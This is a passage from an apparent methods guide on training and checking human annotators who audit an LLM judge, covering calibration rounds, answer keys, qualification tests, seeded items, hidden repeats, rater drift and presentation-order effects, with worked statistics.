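The narrow questions probably made a longer calibration round less necessary. Liu and colleagues asked about specific properties of each dialogue rather than simply whether it was valid. In the audit, annotators' agreement was κ = 0.83 on the criterion tested by asking whether the user's new message withdrew or replaced an earlier request, and 0.71 on the vaguer question of whether the dialogue read coherently. No labels from before the practice hour have been published, so nobody can tell how much the hour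 itself contributed to agreement.

Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (July 2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, checked AI models that grade recordings of a customer-service voice agent. Three annotators who had never used the product each scored five recorded conversations alone, on eight scales from 1 to 5. They then met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements scale by scale and agreed on how to interpret the unclear cases. But they left the written descriptions of the scales unchanged and kept only informal notes.

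Large differences remained. Over the 209 recordings in the main study, one annotator's average score for speech clarity was 3.74 and another's was 4.85. Sayyad and colleagues also concluded that people still disagreed about what two of the other scales meant, one of which measured whether the agent adapted its speaking rate. A 5 meant that the agent matched the caller's pace perfectly, and a 3 meant that its pace was acceptable but fixed. An agent that began too fast and then slowed down has no obvious place on this scale. Five recordings can supply at most one example of each score, so the annotators had little guidance beyond the written descriptions, which did not include what they had agreed in the meeting.

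*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, December 2025), a study of AI-written reports on data, had no reference answers because Gan and colleagues consider the notion of a good insight subjective. Four annotators compared pairs of reports, each made up of a chart and an insight drawn from it, and chose the better one. Beforehand, they reviewed a practice sequence together and discussed what each criterion meant, such as whether an insight was unexpected or useful. In the main study, agreement among the annotators' rankings was between 0.51 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

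The *STaR-DRO* team also practised together, and for much longer, labelling 100 messages in batches of 20 over several meetings. Joint practice is a good way to find gaps in the guidelines. But unless annotators first label the items alone, which takes little extra time, there is no record of how much they disagreed before the discussion, and a quiet annotator can go along with the group without changing their mind.

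For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, two raters scored the same ten responses independently, then discussed any scores that differed by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 3. This threshold saves time, but it would miss a rater who scored every response one point lower than the other did. Under the protocol, the raters therefore also look for consistent differences, such as one person always scoring too low on a particular scale.

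### How ETS and workplace psychologists train raters

At ETS, scorers first study responses with the scores shown, then practise with the scores hidden and discuss the results. Each scorer then takes a test, working alone through a calibration set. Scorers who fall short of the required agreement get more training and one more attempt, and if they fail again they cannot score during that shift. Those who pass must recalibrate before every later shift.

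Baldwin and colleagues note that scorers often arrive with their own ideas of what makes a good response, and must learn to set these aside and follow the scoring criteria. Training also has to prepare them for responses that the criteria don't cover, such as an unexpected but valid approach. McCaffrey and colleagues want the calibration test to cover all the score levels, or at least the most common ones, and to use only answers on which the experts agree.

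A small audit team can copy this sequence, though excluding people is harder. If Ines fails twice, the team loses a third of its labels or has to find and train a replacement. Most small teams will prefer to keep training her, which makes it more important to record her results.

Psychologists who study job performance use a similar method called *frame-of-reference training*. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981, after an older approach that warned raters against common errors had given inconsistent results. In a typical session, the trainer reads out the definition of each quality to be rated, such as decisiveness, and describes behaviour that earns a high, middling or low score. The trainees watch a video of someone at work and rate them. The trainer writes the ratings on a board, the group discusses them, and the trainer then explains what score the performance should have received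 and why.

The trainees learn a common standard from scored examples, and research on job ratings has generally found that this makes raters more accurate. Scored examples also give more guidance than a warning. If the team tells Tom not to be too lenient, he still doesn't know how strictly to score, but he can learn that from the Apollo answer. However, experts set the target scores, and psychologists have long argued over whether such scores should be treated as correct.

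### Agreeing with a key or with each other

None of the three audits with shorter rounds describes an answer key for its practice items. Their annotators were calibrating to one another, which can make labels consistent without making them right. McClellan points out that two raters "can agree and both be wrong in the same way". Le and colleagues list several causes of high agreement besides correct labels, including shared cultural bias and a shared misreading of the question.

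Without an answer key, the group could easily have settled on the wrong label for the Apollo item, since Tom and Ines both chose "correct" and outvoted Rosa. They might have adopted Tom's rule, and all three would then have passed similar errors in the audit while agreeing almost perfectly.

Suppose each annotator gives the wrong label to 10% of the items. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 82% of the items, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of the three err on the same item, which has probability

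$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

If discussion has taught all three annotators to make the same mistakes, they agree on every item and the majority label is wrong on 10% of them. Agreement rises from 82% to 100%, but the error rate of the final labels more than triples.

An answer key does not entirely remove the danger of shared mistakes, because the experts who wrote it may share one and pass it on to every annotator. But their reasoning is written down, so outsiders can check it. A team without experts can still include a few items with verifiable answers, which would at least reveal a shared factual error.

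### When disagreement is part of the answer

The main objection to calibration is that it can suppress legitimate disagreement. If five people disagree about whether a reply is condescending, training them until they agree removes information about how readers react. The labels would then reflect the trainer's opinion, even though five people appear to support it.

Whether this matters depends on what the audit measures. In the chatbot audit, annotators judge whether answers break a rule about false statements, so an annotator who applies a different rule is making an error, even if that rule is sensible. An audit of whether readers find replies condescending measures opinions, so an unusual label is as valid as any other. To tell which kind of audit it is running, a team can imagine a careful annotator who understands the question and still disagrees with the reference answer. If the team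 would overrule that annotator, it is measuring whether answers follow a rule. If it would record the label as another view, it should have no reference answer for that question and should calibrate annotators only on the task itself, such as what the scale means and which part of the text to judge.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) tries to remove confusion about the guidelines while keeping real disagreement. The researchers used about 50 pilot items to find unclear or missing rules. After revising the guidelines, they had five people label each item independently and treated the remaining disagreement as meaningful. As evidence, they report that all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items, whereas unclear guidelines should have scattered the labels much more. This argument is weak because an unclear rule often has just two plausible readings,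 which would split the annotators into two groups rather than produce five different labels. Written reasons are better evidence because they show whether people disagree about the item or the instructions.

Many audits fall between the two kinds. Gan and colleagues wanted to know which AI judge best matched expert preferences, but they had the experts align their criteria first. This probably made the comparisons easier to interpret, but the four sets of preferences were no longer fully independent. A team that wants both aligned criteria and independent preferences can save annotators' first impressions from before the discussion.

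### When an annotator proves the reference answer wrong

Reference answers can be wrong, and annotators who study them closely are well placed to notice. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) made multiple-choice questions harder by adding borrowed answer options, and two reviewers then checked 200 of the questions. One recorded 47 questions with more than one defensible answer, while the other recorded 31 and left 25 unresolved. Neither reviewer specialised in the subjects tested, so some of these doubts may be mistaken, and about half of the sampled questions had already been flagged. Even so, the counts are high enough that a team should expect annotators to challenge its answer key.

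Annotators may hesitate to contradict an official answer, so it helps to ask them directly whether it is correct. Liu and colleagues used a checklist that included whether the stored database query did what the user had requested. The annotators rejected 11 of the 250 dialogues in which the user changed their mind, most often because the query did not match the request.

When an annotator objects to a reference answer, they should write down the evidence, and someone who did not write that answer should check it. If the answer is wrong, the team corrects it, keeps the old version with a date and tells every annotator. It also looks for other reference items that rest on the same reasoning, and rescores any calibration results that used them. If both labels are defensible, the item can stay for discussion but should no longer count towards scores. In a set of ten, one wrong reference answer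 would lower a perfect annotator's score by ten percentage points.

Mistaken reasoning is simple to correct while the annotators are still practising. If the correction comes after they have started on the audit items, they may already have applied that reasoning to some of the items. The team then has to identify the affected items and have all three annotators relabel them, still without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team should keep both sets of labels.

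*Turkish MMLU Pro* kept its model scores based on the original keys, and *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of how fully AI agents report their work, kept 14 disputed items as errata. This is reasonable for a published benchmark, because readers can still reproduce the scores and see which items are in doubt. But reference items used to train annotators need correcting, because an error in them can affect every later label.

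Objections catch only some of the errors in the reference answers, because annotators object when their own label differs from the key. A wrong answer that everyone accepts goes unchallenged. Rereading only the items where the judge's label differs from the key has the same flaw. A second expert should therefore recheck a few reference items that nobody has questioned.

A correct answer can also become wrong. McClellan's example is whether Pluto is a planet, and a chatbot audit will have many more, such as who holds a political office. Such reference items need a date, and the team should check them again before using them in another audit.

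## How well calibration works and how long it lasts

After two practice rounds, Rosa, Tom and Ines apply the same rule to the practice items, but the team still has to judge whether they will do so on the 100 audit items. Most research on this comes from essay scoring and workplace ratings, with a few recent experiments on tasks closer to AI evaluation. Practice with feedback usually makes people more accurate, though the gain varies a lot. A ten-item test catches only some of the people who haven't learned the standard, and a small audit has room for few checks afterwards.

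### What practice and feedback achieve

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts each, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was the human one. They randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer after every pair or to see their results only at the end. The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, and the other group 55.4%, little better than guessing. Only the immediate-feedback group improved during the task, with the odds of a correct answer rising by about 5% per trial.

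Seeing the right answers was enough to make participants rely less on a bad rule of thumb, even though nobody explained how AI text differs from human text. Many participants assumed that the more readable text was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high when this assumption held as when it failed. With feedback, they were about three times as high. Participants without feedback did worse than chance when they felt most certain. An annotator like Tom, who is sure of his own rule, may therefore need to see reference answers before he notices a problem with it.

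In a calibration round, however, feedback stops before the real annotation begins. Milička and colleagues gave feedback throughout, so their experiment cannot show how much of the gain would have lasted after it stopped.

Annotators also seem to learn more from examples than from advice. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) compared three short trainings for a similar task: written tips, labelled examples with explanations, and labelled pairs to compare. Only the examples with explanations produced a significant overall gain over no training. The gain was 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but it was not significant for any single type of text. Agreement stayed very low (α at most 0.11), and higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy.

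*Rater training*, a 2017 experiment in workplace psychology, tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately. Making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The instructional content made raters agree more with one another, but no more accurate than a control group. This suggests that a team with one hour for training would do better to label reference items and go through the answers than to sit through a long presentation of the guidelines.

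Roch, Woehr and colleagues pooled the research on frame-of-reference training in *Rater training revisited* (2012) and concluded that it improves accuracy. Their meta-analysis covered more than four times as many studies as its 1994 predecessor. The gain depended on how researchers defined accuracy, and was among the largest for a measure called *Borman's differential accuracy*. For each quality, this measure correlates a rater's scores with the target scores across the people being rated. A correlation ignores the general level of the scores, so a rater who gives everyone one point too few can still get a perfect correlation. But an audit that reports a judge's accuracy or a dataset's error rate depends on that level. The meta-analysis therefore gives stronger support for training people who rank responses than for training people who estimate how many are wrong.

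One randomised trial found no significant benefit from rater training. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then used four assessment tools to rate trainees' stitching and knot-tying. Reliability and validity tended to be better in the trained group, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped. The result is compatible with a useful benefit or none, and a small AI audit would be even less likely to detect a benefit.

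How much annotators can gain from training also depends on how well they perform beforehand. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers who scored a speaking test. In the first session, before any training and before they had seen the scoring criteria, their severity and consistency already met the usual standard for such tests. Davis thinks the example responses in that session may have been enough for them to reach it. Training still increased their agreement. Milička's participants, by contrast, started close to chance and had much more room to improve.

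### Calibration in AI evaluation

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) tested annotators before and after a calibration workshop. Seven graduate students in clinical fields scored chatbot replies to people seeking mental-health support. The students labelled one set alone, discussed their disagreements in the workshop, and then labelled a second set. Three experts supplied the reference answers. After the researchers dropped one annotator for quality reasons, the remaining six matched the experts on 78.8% of scores. For six of the 20 attributes, a score next to the experts' could count as a match.

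This design cannot show how much the workshop helped, because there was no group without a workshop and the second set may have been easier than the first. Removing an annotator for poor quality also raises the average of those who remain, even if nobody has learned anything. In a crossover design, half the annotators would label set A before the workshop and set B after it, and the other half would do the reverse, so any difference in difficulty between the sets would affect both rounds equally.

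Badawi and colleagues also published the time and money they spent. Expert calibration and writing the manual took 40 hours and cost $2,500, and onboarding and workshops took another 15 hours and cost $1,500. The main labelling took 163 hours and cost $6,528. Preparation used a quarter of the hours and 38% of the money. Much of that preparation would be the same for 100 items as for several thousand, so it would take a larger share of the time and money in a small audit.

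Continuing contact with annotators may help too, but the evidence is weaker. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups for about a year as they wrote conversations for testing AI systems that answer from documents. Annotators inside IBM could talk directly to the researchers, while those at an outside company received all feedback through an intermediary. The inside group produced better conversations, but fewer of them and with less variety. It was also paid by the hour, while the outside group was paid per task, so the difference may not come from the feedback alone. The results also may not apply to labelling, which is a different skill from writing conversations.

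### What a short test can tell

Suppose the team wants proof that each annotator has learned the standard, and sets a test of ten new reference items with a pass mark of eight. If an annotator labels each item correctly with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, the chance of passing is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

An annotator with 70% accuracy has a 38% chance of passing, and one with 90% accuracy has a 93% chance. The table also covers a second attempt, assuming the annotator learns nothing in between, and two longer tests with the same 80% pass mark.

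| Annotator's true accuracy | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10, two attempts | 16 of 20 | 60 of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 62% | 24% | 4% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% | 63% | 57% |
| 90% | 93% | over 99% | 96% | over 99% |

A retake without effective training in between mainly lets weak annotators through. Even if Rosa, Tom and Ines are each right 90% of the time, there is a 20% chance that at least one of them fails the ten-item test on the first attempt. Raising the pass mark to nine would cut the chance of passing to 15% for an annotator who is right 70% of the time, but one who is right 90% of the time would fail about a quarter of the time. This may still be worthwhile for a small team, because an annotator who fails needs another practice session, while a poor annotator who passes affects a third of the labels.

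The score is a rough measurement. For eight correct answers out of ten, the Wilson interval for true accuracy runs from 49% to 94%.

Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, tested how well short calibration tests work. Forty-five people scored 75 calibration essays and then 100 more from the writing section of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Experts had already established the correct scores. People who did better in calibration also scored the later essays more accurately. The full 75-essay test predicted later accuracy better than a ten-essay test, but the two gave the same pass or fail result for 87% of the raters.

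That leaves about six of the 45 in a different category. The 87% match also depends on how many people pass. If 85% of raters pass the long test, a short test that passes everyone will match it 85% of the time. Ricker-Pedley also tried failing anyone who gave a score far from the correct one. On the short tests, this rule made the classification much worse, because a single mistake could fail a rater.

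Evidence from live scoring is less encouraging. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analysed 1,329 people who scored short written answers in American school tests. To qualify, they had to give the exact score on at least seven of ten responses in one of two sets, with no score two points off in the set they passed. Those who did better in qualification were only slightly more accurate later. A qualification score ten percentage points higher went with an average error less than 0.01 points lower, when the average error across all raters was 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. This is probably partly because everyone in the data had passed, which left few poor performers to compare. Raters who had been two points off at least once during qualification later had an average error 0.02 points higher than the others.

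The choice of test items also matters. In the same study, differences between responses accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between raters for only 3%. Almost anyone will pass a test of easy items. Schroeder and colleagues, who measured how suggestions from GPT-4 sway annotators, tested their crowdworkers on four quotes on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. Passing such a test shows little more than that someone has understood the task.

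*When Empathy Misses the Goal* explicitly leaves its calibration round ungraded, which is reasonable because ten items are too few to establish an annotator's accuracy. A team that does the same should still record every answer, because Tom's two wrong labels may show which rule he has misunderstood.

### How long it lasts

Many audits of 100 items take a day or two, so the team mainly needs to know whether calibration lasts that long. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, followed 46 experienced raters who each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring. They concluded that calibrating less often than daily was unlikely to reduce accuracy for these essays. The result may depend on the type of essay question, and the study's mix of good and bad essays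 differed from what raters usually see.

Breaks appear to harm accuracy more than consecutive days of work do. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) found that GRE raters were less accurate in live scoring after more days away. If Ines labels half the items on Monday and the rest two weeks later, she should recalibrate on new reference items before the second half, even though she has done only one day's work.

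Over longer periods, raters as a group show little sign of getting worse. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found no meaningful change in average accuracy over time, although individuals varied considerably from day to day. But supervisors monitored these raters and gave them feedback, so the finding does not show what would happen without supervision.

In *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, Choi and Wolfe (2020) found that new essay raters became more accurate on average with experience, though at different rates. An extra session with a mentor raised accuracy on calibration essays by about 6%. The effect was smaller on the essays used to monitor live scoring. Choi and Wolfe attribute the difference to the calibration test, which had already kept weaker raters out of live scoring.

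This learning is a problem for small audits because an annotator with 100 items may finish while still learning, whereas an essay rater can learn over hundreds of responses. More practice would let annotators do some of this learning before the audit.

An annotator's labelling can also change from one day to another without becoming clearly less accurate. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two researchers judged whether a phrasing in scientific papers was annoying. One of them used the "annoying" label almost twice as often in the second batch as in the first, and there was no correct answer to check either batch against. The other researcher's rate for papers from 2026 hardly changed, but all four of their "annoying" labels for papers from 2019 came in the second batch. The second batch was labelled after the first had been analysed, which may have made both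 researchers more alert to the phrasing. A small team can avoid this by not analysing any results until everyone has finished labelling.

### Seeded items during labelling

Seeded items, which have known answers, can provide evidence of whether annotators kept to the standard after passing a test. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people who write instructions for AI labelling tools, reports that researchers use such items in crowdsourcing to identify inattentive workers, to give some workers' labels more weight or exclude them, and to train workers or correct them in real time.

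Correcting annotators in real time suits a long project better than a small audit. There, labels made before and after a correction would follow different standards, and the corrections would reveal that some items are tests. It is better for a small team to score the seeded items at the end of a session, without telling the annotators which ones they were.

Large testing programmes can monitor people closely this way. In the American school tests, seeded responses made up 5% of the work and produced 644,670 scores, or about 485 per rater. But in an audit of 100 items, 5% is only five items. The next table shows how often a simple alarm would detect a fall in an annotator's accuracy from 90% to 70%, how often it would go off for an annotator who is still at 90%, and how many extra labels it would require with three annotators.

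| Seeded items | Alarm goes off at | Catches a fall to 70% | False alarm at 90% | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 errors | 47% | 8% | 15 |
| 10 | 3 errors | 62% | 7% | 30 |
| 20 | 5 errors | 76% | 4% | 60 |

With five seeded items, the alarm misses more than half of serious declines. Twenty seeded items work much better, but they increase everyone's workload by a fifth and require 20 reference answers that the annotators have not seen. These figures assume that accuracy was low for the whole session. If it fell halfway through, only the later seeded items would reveal the fall, so the team should spread the seeded items across the sequence.

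An alarm justifies a closer look at someone's labels, but not discarding them. Errors that all follow one rule, such as ignoring false side remarks, point to a misunderstanding that the annotator can correct before relabelling the affected items. Scattered errors suggest fatigue or carelessness, which a new explanation will not fix.

### Hidden repeats

Hidden repeats need no reference answers, because they compare an annotator's label with the same person's earlier one. In the study of annoying phrasing, the researchers took 40 items from early in each annotator's sequence in each batch and showed them again later under new identifiers. This added 80 labels per person to a pool of 1,000 items.

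The first annotator kept 61 of the 80 labels (76%) and the second kept 67 (84%). Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Seven of the first annotator's changes and two of the second's involved "annoying", the label the study was about. Seven is a lot, because the first annotator applied that label to only about 9% of the pool, which is equivalent to about seven items in 80. Three of those changes added the label and four removed it, so the overall rate hardly changed. Such changes matter much less in an audit that reports only a rate than in one that publishes a list of faulty items.

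Hidden repeats also help to interpret disagreement between annotators. For "annoying", each of the two researchers agreed with themselves far more often than with the other, so they did differ in taste. The raw figures alone would suggest that their disagreements were mostly noise, because they gave the same label to 73.6% of items, and the first researcher agreed with their own earlier labels only 76% of the time.

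Repeating items after a longer interval is a harder test of consistency. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then relabelled them two weeks later. They gave the same label 74% of the time on average, ranging from 69% when judging sentiment to 81% when deciding whether a word refers to something. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so consistency would probably be higher on a typical set. They also cite two studies in which consistency declined as the interval grew, one over minutes to days and the other over weeks. Repeats within one session may overstate consistency because people remember their first answer.

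A simple model turns consistency into an error rate. Suppose each item has two possible labels, and on each showing the annotator departs from their own usual judgement with probability $e$, independently. The chance of the same label both times is

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

In *Consistency is Key*, people who labelled texts as offensive or not offensive repeated their label 74.4% of the time, which gives $e \approx 0.15$. An LLM judge that perfectly captured such an annotator's usual judgement would still match only about 85% of their labels, because the annotator's own labels are inconsistent.

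Few researchers report whether an annotator gives the same item the same label twice. *Consistency is Key* searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational-linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported this consistency within annotators.

A small audit gives an imprecise estimate of an annotator's consistency. When the first annotator in the phrasing study later labelled another set with ten hidden repeats, all ten labels stayed the same. The Wilson interval for ten out of ten goes down to 72%, so this result is compatible with the earlier 76%. Ten repeats can reveal someone answering almost at random, but they cannot distinguish a fairly consistent annotator from a very consistent one.

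Repeated items also cannot reveal a mistake that an annotator makes consistently. If Tom always ignores false side remarks, he will give the same wrong label both times. A reference item with a false side remark would reveal the mistake, so the two checks complement each other.

Giving each of three annotators ten seeded items and ten repeats takes 60 extra labels. With the same effort, they could label 20 more audit items, but this would reduce the margin of error on the 88% match rate only from about 6.4 to 5.8 percentage points. The checks are usually the better use of that effort, since more items would not reveal a wrong standard.

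### Rescoring to detect a change of standard

When an audit runs over several weeks, or a team repeats it a year later, annotators can relabel some of the earlier items to show whether the standard has changed. Testing organisations call this *trend scoring*. Teams often choose equal numbers of items from each score level, so that rare scores are well represented, and then compare the old and new averages. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found that the usual analysis can give seriously biased results and that only one that takes this selection into account works.

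For example, suppose 20 of the 100 answers in the chatbot audit are incorrect, and an annotator mislabels 10% of the incorrect answers and 10% of the correct ones. On the first pass, the annotator labels 26 answers "incorrect": 18 of the 20 incorrect answers and 8 of the 80 correct ones. The team then draws ten items labelled "incorrect" and ten labelled "correct" for rescoring. Some of the ten "incorrect" labels were mistakes, and the annotator will correct most of them. On average, the annotator will now label 6.5 of the first ten items and 1.2 of the second ten "incorrect". The number of "incorrect" labels falls from ten to about eight, so the annotator seems to have become more lenient although their standard has not changed.

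Weighting each group by its share of the first labels removes the error:

$$0.26 \times 0.654 + 0.74 \times 0.122 \approx 0.26.$$

The estimated share of "incorrect" labels is 26% on both passes. In a small audit, drawing the rescored items at random from the whole set is simpler because it makes the weights unnecessary.

Detecting a real shift requires rescoring more items than is practical in most small audits. With two possible labels, the evidence is the number of changes in each direction. If the standard is stable and the sample is random, a change is equally likely to go either way. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. By the usual 5% threshold, the smallest result that would show a shift is six changes, all in the same direction. With 20 rescored items and an annotator who repeats 84% of labels, only about three will change.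 Pooling the three annotators' changes helps if they have all drifted the same way, but can hide a shift in one person.

### From essays to AI audits

The arithmetic of short tests applies to any task with right and wrong labels. So does the problem with rescoring, which comes from how the team selects items. The size and duration of the training effect are less certain.

Wendler's raters were experienced essay scorers, so calibration reminded them of a standard they had used many times. Rosa, Tom and Ines learned their rule this week, and may forget it sooner than the three days suggest. Chatbot answers also vary more than essays on a single question. An annotator who has practised on historical facts may not know how to apply the rule to medical advice. The dependence on question type that Wendler and colleagues found is a reason to include each major kind of item in the practice set.

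The raters who accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy had passed a qualification test and worked under supervision, so a small team without those safeguards can't assume its annotators will differ as little. In the audit of customer-service recordings by Sayyad and colleagues, annotators had only a short practice round, and two of them differed by more than one point on speech clarity.

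None of these experiments randomly assigned people auditing an LLM judge to receive calibration or not. A single small audit could not settle whether calibration helps them, because ten practice items before training and ten after can show only very large gains. But if 20 teams of three annotators kept their practice labels and used the crossover design, they could pool 600 labels from before calibration and 600 from after.

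## How presentation order changes labels

Calibration gives annotators a common rule, but the rule is vague for some items. Suppose one of the 100 chatbot answers gives the Nile's length as about 6,600 kilometres, when the usual figure is 6,650. Rosa, Tom and Ines have agreed to accept ordinary rounding, but they could read this figure as either rounding or an error. Tom's label may depend on whether he has just read a flawless answer or an absurd one, and on whether the Nile answer comes third or ninetieth in his sequence.

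### Five possible causes

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why order might matter. The table applies five of them to the Nile answer.

| Cause | What happens to Tom | Pattern in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | He has just read an answer full of errors, so this one looks good | The worse the previous item, the better the current label |
| Assimilation | He has just marked an answer incorrect and starts from that judgement | Labels resemble the ones just before them |
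| Gambler's fallacy | He has marked three answers incorrect in a row and feels that a correct one is due | Labels alternate too often, especially after a long run |
| A standard that settles | He is still deciding how much rounding to allow | Labels are unstable early in the session and then level off |
| Fatigue | He no longer bothers to look up the figure | Mistakes increase with position and decrease after a break |

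Contrast and the gambler's fallacy are easy to confuse because both make consecutive labels differ. One way to separate them is to compare the labels given after a slightly wrong answer with those given after a terrible one. Tom marked both earlier answers "incorrect", so the gambler's fallacy would affect his next label equally in either case, while contrast would make him more lenient after the terrible answer.

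Assimilation and drift can be hard to tell apart. If Tom is lenient for half an hour, his consecutive labels will resemble each other even if no answer influences the next. A falling rate of "incorrect" labels is also ambiguous, because Tom may be missing errors or may have become more relaxed about what he counts as an error. Reference answers help distinguish these two cases, because a tired annotator misses clear errors, whereas a more relaxed one also rejects fewer correct answers.

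### Testing for the influence of the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested four crowdsourced tasks with a simple regression:

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold}_t + \eta$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to the item in position $t$, $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the same annotator's previous label, $\text{Gold}_t$ is the expert label for the current item, and $\eta$ is random noise. If annotators judge each item on its own, the previous label adds no information beyond the expert label, so $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive $\beta_1$ suggests assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

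Two of the tasks had only two possible labels, so Mathur and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the odds of a label. They also controlled for how often each worker chose "true" overall. Without this control, a worker who chose "true" for almost every item would seem to be copying their previous label.

In the entailment task, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the event task they decided which of two events happened first. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, $\beta_1$ was −0.17 for entailment and −0.57 for event order. If a worker would label an item "true" half the time after a "false", the chance after a "true" falls to 46% for entailment and 36% for event order. Neither coefficient was significant across all workers, but that group included people who gave every item the same label.

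Mathur and colleagues leave open whether contrast or the gambler's fallacy is responsible. For event order, contrast seems a poor explanation and the gambler's fallacy fits more easily, since "A came first" is not a better or worse answer than "B came first".

Translation ratings showed the opposite pattern. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well a machine translation preserved the meaning of a human one, with 100 translations in each batch. The researchers standardised each worker's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. $\beta_1$ was 0.030 for the most reliable workers and 0.192 for workers who had failed the quality checks.

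Among the reliable workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third. This drop is consistent with workers gradually settling on a standard. They had almost no instructions about what the scores meant, so they had to develop their own standard as they went along.

A coefficient of 0.03 is tiny, but Mathur and colleagues found a larger effect when they grouped the translations by whether the previous one had received a low, middle or high score. When each translation had one worker's score, those that followed a high score were rated 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but the workers on a batch shared this error because they all saw the translations in the same order.

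The two analyses don't quite agree, since a coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07. The regression probably understates the effect. In place of an expert score, it used the average rating from workers who had seen the same order, and that average already contained the shared error. The comparison of groups did not control for quality, and with only 12 batches, the translations that came after good ones may have been slightly better by chance. The 0.12 is therefore a rough estimate.

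Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect for any single emotion when workers rated 100 news headlines for anger, joy and other feelings. Workers gave six other ratings between two ratings of the same emotion, which may have weakened the influence of the earlier one. The test also had only 1,000 scores per emotion, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one for translations.

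A small audit can run this regression but will detect only large effects. Three annotators who each label 100 items produce 297 pairs of consecutive labels. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and marks about a quarter of the answers "incorrect", the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect when the previous label changes the chance of an "incorrect" label by about 11 percentage points. A non-significant result from such an audit is weak evidence that order had no effect.

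The test is easier to interpret if the team uses the previous item's final label instead of the annotator's own label for it. In a random order, the quality of the previous answer is unrelated to whether Tom is going through a lenient spell, so the team cannot mistake drift for assimilation.

One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* described a contrast effect: they became more alert to objectivity after several subjective texts. Each annotator saw the 1,000 texts in a different random order, and the paper suggests that this may partly explain why their scores correlated only moderately (0.53 to 0.68). The paper does not measure the effect, and order is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Even a $\beta_1$ of −0.2, far stronger than the effect among reliable translation raters, would add only about 4% to the variance of the scores, lowering a correlation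 of 0.65 to about 0.62.

### Trained raters

Mathur and colleagues studied crowdworkers and asked whether experts would show the same effects. Research on essay scoring suggests they do. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) summarises a 2011 study by Attali, who found that professional raters on a large standardised test pulled their scores towards those they had just given. The effect was weaker when more time passed between essays. Davis also found small but significant correlations between consecutive scores when experienced teachers marked a speaking test.

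*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* added new data from a Chinese university entrance examination, in which 88 raters gave 146,727 scores to English essays over five days. A computer distributed the essays at random. For each score, the researchers counted how many of the rater's previous nine essays had received a high mark, meaning 16 or more out of 20. Essays scored 0.59 points higher on average (13% of a standard deviation) when four of the previous nine had received high marks than when only one had. When all nine had, the difference was 1.8 points (40% of a standard deviation), but this was the case for only 0.2% of scores.

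The effect was close to zero for some raters and more than twice the average for others. It was weaker among more experienced raters. It was stronger among raters whose scores more often differed enough from a colleague's to require a third opinion. Raters' lenient and strict spells could produce the same correlation, so some of this apparent assimilation may be drift in their standards.

Older experiments found contrast instead. In 1975, Hales and Tokar had college students score mediocre essays that came after either good or poor ones, and the students gave higher scores after the poor ones. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* points out that most such experiments used untrained raters and few essays. It suggests that assimilation is more likely when the items are similar and the raters are confident and lack the energy or motivation to compare them carefully.

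By that reasoning, calibrated annotators would tend towards assimilation when working through 100 similar chatbot answers, and contrast would be more likely if the set mixed excellent answers with absurd ones. But the paper also cites a 2008 study of the United States medical licensing examination that found contrast using a similar method, so a team cannot be sure of the direction of the effect in advance.

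### Changes over a session

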